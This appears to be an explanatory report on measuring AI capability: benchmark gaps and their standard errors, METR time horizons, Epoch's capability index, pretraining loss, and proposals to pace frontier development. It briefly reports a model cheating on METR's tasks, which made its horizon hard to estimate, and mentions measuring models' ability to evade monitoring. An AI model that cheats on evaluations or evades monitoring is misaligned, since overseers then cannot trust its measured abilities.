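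The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Zeeb counts five benchmarks on which Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Sol at launch, and Fable 5.1 won all five. OpenAI's table, published two days later, has Sol ahead of Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, HealthBench Professional, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. Every number in both tables could be correct. If two models were equal, one would hardly ever win 15 of 17 benchmarks by luck alone, but OpenAI did not choose its benchmarks at random.

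### Astra against Fable 5.1

These are six of the rows in which both models have a score, with the standard error of each gap for independent models and one run per task:

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 64.6% | 52.6% | +12.0 | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 41 | 97.6% | 87.8% | +9.8 | 5.6 |
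| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | 74.1% | 67.4% | +6.7 | 6.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.0% | 93.7% | +2.3 | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 57.9% | 55.8% | +2.1 | 8.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 2,500 | 57.2% | 65.0% | −7.8 | 1.4 |

Only the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable 5.1 leads, is more than twice its standard error. Even that gap is not certain to be real, because the standard error doesn't cover differences in the tools each company gave its model. Comparing the models task by task and repeating the runs would shrink the other standard errors. The lead on Terminal-Bench-Science is probably real, because it is 28 points on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is little more than one task, which is too small to show a real difference.

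Fable 5.1 also leads by 4.5 points on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in OpenAI's table. The index combines scores using fixed weights, but which model is better overall depends on how much each kind of work matters to the user. Suppose a user cares only about long scientific analyses and hard academic questions, and gives Terminal-Bench-Science a weight of w and Humanity's Last Exam a weight of 1 − w. Astra's combined lead is then 12.0w − 7.8(1 − w), which is positive when w is above about 0.39. A laboratory that mainly processes data would therefore choose Astra, while a reference service for academics would choose Fable 5.1.

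A user doesn't need weights if one model is at least as good as the other at everything the user cares about. This is rarer than one might expect, though some apparent reversals are only noise. In Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 4.1 points at connecting systems and trails it by 4.5 at diagnosing faults, so the two are almost level if both halves of the benchmark have equal weight. Each half has 100 tasks, which gives each gap a standard error of almost seven points, larger than the gap itself.

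### When a ranking is sound

A tester who wants to rank two models on a benchmark should run both on the same version of the tasks and fix the settings before anyone sees a score. The set-up has to suit both models, because changing it can move a score by more than the gap between them. According to R&D World, Opus 4.8 gained eight points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Anthropic changed the harness. The gap should also be at least twice its standard error, calculated by comparing the models' scores task by task, and too large for faulty tasks to explain. Even then, the ranking applies only to work that resembles the tasks.

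Fable 5's lead on APEX-SWE easily passes the statistical test, but Mercor's later results are a reason for caution. Fable 5 solved 69.7% of the diagnosis tasks in June and 54.2% on the later leaderboard. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so something about the benchmark or the model's safeguards probably changed.

A company with enough tasks of its own can avoid most of these problems by testing both models on them. Under Miller's assumptions, it would detect a ten-point gap 80% of the time with about 350 tasks run once each, or about 110 tasks run ten times each.

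## Measuring capability by the length of human tasks

Percentage scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because they depend on how difficult the tasks are. METR instead reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. This makes it easier to compare models released years apart. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's is about five hours.

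### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

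METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task's length is √(2 × 8), or four hours.

The model then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A program scores each attempt, and human reviewers check the runs that look like cheating. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

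ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from four to eight.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Halving eight hours twice gives two hours, so for a two-hour task the natural logarithm of the odds of success is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The odds are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, so the model's 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours. Its predicted success rate on a 40-hour task is 20%.

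In this example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found in real models. A user who needs reliable results can therefore expect them only on tasks much shorter than the headline figure. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be a little over two minutes. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate a great deal.

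Models are less likely to complete tasks that take people longer. In its summary of the paper (2025), METR attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge that single steps require. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps. Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can double a horizon. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

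### What a horizon does not mean

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert eight hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work on its own for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon, since an agent might work all night on a ten-minute task without solving it.

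An agent can't reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. An example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore not raise the share of these tasks it solved much above two thirds.

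METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Yet screenshots of METR's chart circulate widely, often with the suggestion that models will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

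### From seven months to less than four

The 2025 paper tested 13 frontier models released since 2019. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the frontier had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time now depended on both the tasks and the starting year:

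| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but neither measures the rate precisely. For models since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time on version 1.1 runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of between 11-fold and fivefold a year.

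The tasks then started to become too easy for the models. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

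The interval was so wide because few tasks were hard enough for the model. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. The collection had only 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to Cotra. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with these tasks. In June, cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure, and METR's three estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270.

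### The update of November 2026

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of tasks called TH2, and the update also covers a capability index, MCI. TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

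The length of tasks that AI models can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a person, reportedly doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

These figures fit the earlier measurements well. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6, enough time for 1.9 doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 46, close to a 40-hour week. The match is partly luck, since the two estimates come from different tasks and the one for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, also falls between the version 1.1 estimates of 131 and 89 days. The longer tasks therefore show no slowdown, but they don't clearly show further acceleration either, because the faster of those two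 older estimates already implied more than tenfold growth a year.

Faster doubling makes the forecast dates much earlier. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A model with a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 is only about two doublings short of that. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it around April 2027.

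Measuring such a model would be difficult. To find tasks it fails, METR would need ones that take people longer than a month, and timing people on even one of them would be expensive.

### The people behind the timings

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR usually has about four human attempts at a task, and that for 29% of the version 1.1 tasks it used an expert's estimate because it had no valid timing. Human times are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR had them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

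Many timed attempts also fail. On one large group of tasks in the original paper, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR calculates a task's length from the successes alone, so it leaves out someone who gives up after ten hours, even though the task would have taken them longer than that.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to see how much these problems matter. Including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because it increases the estimated task lengths. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. If the timings were systematically wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

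An error that affects all of METR's task times equally would not change the doubling time, which depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task took twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double and the ratios would stay the same. Even an error of 2.3 times is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would shift a forecast by about four months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the hard tasks look shorter than they would for an average expert, the newest models' horizons are too low, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort growth in either direction. If experts tend to overestimate the length of work that takes weeks, growth would look faster than it is.

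The people METR times are skilled professionals, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they have never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this unfamiliarity on some of METR's own software problems and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take a maintainer between two and eight hours.

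METR answers that a horizon describes what a new hire or freelancer could do, not an experienced member of the team. Models' results on METR's own software problems agreed with their horizons when Kwa and colleagues measured task length by the contractors' times. A company whose engineers know their code well can apply the same correction, since a task they would finish in a day may be as hard for a model as a benchmark task of a week or more.

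### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

When METR introduced version 1.1, the horizon of one GPT-4 model fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, the trend became steeper, although the models had not changed. METR had also switched to a different harness, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, the switch lowered the horizon of OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

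METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old. It considers the new collection better and accepts the resulting change in the trend. That is reasonable for a research group improving its own test, but it means that the difference between 165 days and 131 should not be taken as evidence that models are improving faster.

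Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of human time that the benchmark's builders had collected. They again found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time. They suspect that the estimates are too low for easy repairs, which would make the older models' horizons look too short and the growth since then look too fast.

Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They replaced it with a flexible curve, fitted to METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

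Frontier models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the growth in those years probably overstates how much the models improved. Current models are far beyond it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their flexible curve predicts success on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line does. They recommend drawing the same kind of plot whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks. Another flat stretch among tasks of 50 or 100 hours would make the next few doublings easier than the last few.

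### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Real work often has neither, so critics object that a horizon overstates what a model could do in a job. METR largely agrees that the level of the horizon is too high for such work. Kwa and colleagues rated all but their shortest tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. In later work, METR found that agents also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

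Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If messiness only divides every time horizon by a constant, models will reach a given horizon later, but the growth rate will be the same. However, even the messiest tasks in the study had automatic scoring, so this is weak evidence about work that no program can score.

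Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the growth rate is wrong too. Naam compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings at 3.6 months each, horizons on real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the lag would grow every year.

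Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks, rather than using horizons measured by METR. The conversion adds an error of unknown size. The internal figures may also include requests that nobody could have completed, whereas METR made sure that a person had completed each of its original 170 tasks at least once. Impossible requests would lower the internal horizon for every model, so they would explain a widening gap less well unless staff also gave the newer models harder work. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question.

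### Two tests of judgment

With the November update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't easily score. It chose tasks that matter for automating AI research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth running.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites *MIT Technology Review*. The standard is demanding because the judges design evaluations for a living, and many competent engineers might also fail to meet it. A count of useful designs also doesn't show partial progress, because a design that needs one more revision counts the same as a worthless one.

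In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This test is the easier of the two to interpret because it has a human result. Its weakness is that careful philosophers often disagree about whether an argument is good. If the standard is the average opinion of a group of people, a model can lose points either for being wrong or for noticing a flaw that most of the group missed.

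METR's results show continued exponential growth on tasks with a checkable answer and weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is much harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about AI forecasts, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks.

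GPT-6 Astra's results on scientific benchmarks suggest the same thing. Its gains were large on analyses that someone had already specified and small when the agent had to choose the method. But METR has tested only two kinds of judgment, and neither result shows how fast models' judgment is improving.

A model with a longer time horizon would not necessarily be better at such work. An experienced researcher might need only an afternoon to choose between two research directions, which makes the choice a four-hour task, and Astra's horizon is about ten times as long. But the researcher can choose that quickly because of years spent seeing which ideas worked, and METR does not count those years in the length of the task.

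## Combining many benchmarks into one number

METR's time horizon comes from a single collection of tasks, most of them in software. To measure a model's ability more broadly, researchers combine its results on many benchmarks into one number. They can average the scores or fit a statistical model that estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is.

### Averaging the scores

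The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. In the early September version, Terminal-Bench 4.0 had a weight of 10%, so a ten-point gain on that test raised a model's index score by one point. The arithmetic is easy to check, and buyers can substitute weights that suit their own work.

An average treats every percentage point alike. Going from 45% to 55% on a benchmark raises a model's average as much as going from 85% to 95%, although the first change removes less than a fifth of its failures and the second removes two thirds. Saturated benchmarks add almost nothing to the differences between models' index scores. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, the best and worst models on GPQA Diamond are 3.4 points apart, which would become a third of a point on the index if the benchmark had a weight of 10%. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps replacing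 old tests with harder ones, so the published scores can't show a trend over several years.

### Fitting a scale

Epoch AI designed its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that benchmarks can come and go. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the one psychologists use to score people who answered different test questions. It predicts an AI model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

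expected score = logistic(a × (C − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a steep benchmark, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, models with capabilities of 150, 160 and 170 should score 73%, 88% and 95%. The steps in capability are equal, but the first raises the score by 15 points and the second by seven. Steady progress in capability therefore produces smaller gains in score near the ceiling.

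The method can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard one and scored 73%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1, the third model's capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder. The new model is 10 points above the hard benchmark and the old model is level with the easy one, so the new model is 40 points more capable than the old one.

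Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one test to another. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

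The benchmark scores don't fully determine these numbers. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every steepness. The researchers therefore have to choose the values of two points on the scale. Epoch AI's public scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

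A fitted scale has no published weights, but its scores still depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the influence, and they think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The equation is only approximate, since it lets scores fall to zero, while a model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 25%. It probably also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well enough on them to show where the curve bends.

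### One ability or several

A single number is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. The fitted scale accounts for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The fit had already used those scores, which makes it look better, so METR's time horizons provide a better check. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon to estimate how ECI relates to the logarithm of the horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. ECI explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained the most, at 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

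These correlations are strong partly because the models span several years. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 at almost everything after more than two years of improvements in data, computing power and training methods. Any two benchmarks will therefore correlate when the sample includes both generations, even if they test unrelated skills. Comparing models of a single generation is a harder test. OpenAI's launch table gives scores on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE for six models. Across those six, the correlation between these two coding benchmarks is about −0.3, and without Gemini 3.8 Flash it is close to zero. Six models are very few, but the result shows that a general capability number may be little help in choosing between current rivals.

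ECI's prediction errors also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability number predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI studied this pattern with principal component analysis. The method first finds the combination of benchmarks that explains the most variation between models. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. According to Ho and colleagues, these two components explained most of the variation. The first corresponded roughly to ECI. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because models that scored high on it were strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

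Two models can therefore have the same ECI and suit different jobs. A company that needs code should look at coding results, and one that needs to process scanned drawings should look at results on that kind of task. But the second component comes from models available in 2025, and developers can fix a weakness through training, as Claude Fable 5's later results on FrontierMath suggest.

A strong first component does not prove that models have one underlying faculty. Developers try to improve coding, mathematics and science at the same time, and more computing power helps with all three, so scores could rise together without one. If a company spent its whole budget on one skill, a single number might no longer describe its model well.

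### Has progress sped up?

Because the scale joins old benchmarks to new ones, researchers can use it to measure how fast the best models have improved. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the leading models' capabilities over time and found that the lines fit best when they met in April 2024. Converted to the public scale, the slopes are about eight points a year before that date and 16 after. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

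The method often finds accelerations that aren't there. When Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which progress never changed speed, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The real data gave a ratio of 1.95, just below their detection threshold of two. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration in 2024, though the two measures share some weaknesses.

Later scores fit the faster pace. The best ECI score rose from 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 17 points a year. These scores are estimates, and Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4 overlaps with those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

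The trend also differs by company. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI. Epoch AI's table supports this. OpenAI's best score rose by only 2.5 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by 14 points in the seven months to o1, its first full reasoning model. Anthropic's scores rose more evenly through that period. According to nostalgebraist, the slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025, after OpenAI's had already done so. Rather than the leading score doubling its pace twice, each company may have sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, with Anthropic taking the lead after its speedup.

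Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the index, which adapts Epoch AI's method and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Through Claude Opus 4.6, the trend in Anthropic's scores rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point above it.

METR later estimated that progress on AECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain. The estimate depends on how the trend lines are fitted to the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit well. METR had rejected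 a jump with no change in slope. Outsiders can't determine which fit is right because most of the benchmarks are private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR also has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues included in their November update. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither MCI nor ECI shows a break in early 2026. The lack of a break became puzzling when OpenAI published a different measure of its models.

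### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have 0.51.

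Loss doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions, and no model comes close to a perfect score, so it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Companies rarely publish it, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

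At least part of this has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spread over the whole period from early 2024 to November 2026, the fall is about 0.06 a year, or two to three times the earlier rate rather than seven times. If gw is right, the earlier rate is also too low a baseline, because it includes the stalled years.

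Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the acceleration was less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Even a clear break in loss need not mean an equal break in what finished models can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave several examples, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists. They appear here beside Epoch AI's scores:

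| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Nearly equal | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

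GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points higher on AECI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss therefore does not measure much of what makes a model capable. The two capability indexes differ by about two points at most. Some of that agreement is automatic, because AECI takes most of its roughly 300 models from Epoch AI's public data.

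METR has suggested a way to reconcile the falling loss with the steadily rising indexes. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and ECI and MCI let them use as much as they need. If OpenAI's models quickly got better at this in 2024 and 2025 while their loss hardly moved, and then improved mainly through pretraining in 2026, the indexes could rise at an even pace throughout. This is still a hypothesis, and METR published it in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

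### Using the numbers as limits

These measures matter for policy as well as for comparing products. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. The signatories include Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. Any such rule needs a way to tell when a model has reached that level.

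*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

By Kaplan's figures, a rule based only on a minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports a second objection, that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It might, for instance, leave the kind of code used in the test out of pretraining and teach it in a later stage. The finished model would be just as useful, but its measured loss would stay above the minimum.

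A limit could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, which would let them advance quickly once the limit rose.

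Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, would be easier to define but would not measure gains from better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their range is from no fall to fiftyfold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier.

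Kaplan wants to supplement loss with three other measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first would catch o3. But a company can also easily lower its score on a capability index, for example by testing the model at low effort. Companies want high scores at a product launch, but a capability limit would give them a reason to report low ones. An outside tester would therefore have to look for the harness, tools and effort setting that get the best performance from the model.

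That tester would also need access to the company's unreleased models. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. A limit that applied only at release would come too late to affect how the company trained such a model or used it internally.

### What a point of capability means

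A limit requires only that models can be ranked. Claims about the speed of progress also assume that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Critics argue that no measure of AI meets this condition. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature at 10 degrees as at 80, but there is no comparable evidence that going from 130 to 140 on ECI is the same increase in capability as going from 140 to 150. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar complaint about intelligence tests.

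The distances between models on ECI depend largely on the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues chose it because it is simple and fits the usual shape of benchmark results, but a different S-shaped curve would space the models differently. Converting ECI scores to METR's time horizons also changes the spacing. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, models with an ECI of 130, 140 and 150 have horizons of about 8, 38 and 181 minutes. The two steps are equal in ECI points, but in minutes the second is almost five times as large as the first. Progress that looks steady in ECI points can therefore look like rapid acceleration in minutes, even though the models rank in the same order.

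Neither chart is obviously right. If capability rose in proportion to the time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, would be more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5, with about five. The gain between those two models would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people who used both models would accept that, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic chart. But their impressions can't show that each doubling of the horizon is an equal gain in capability.

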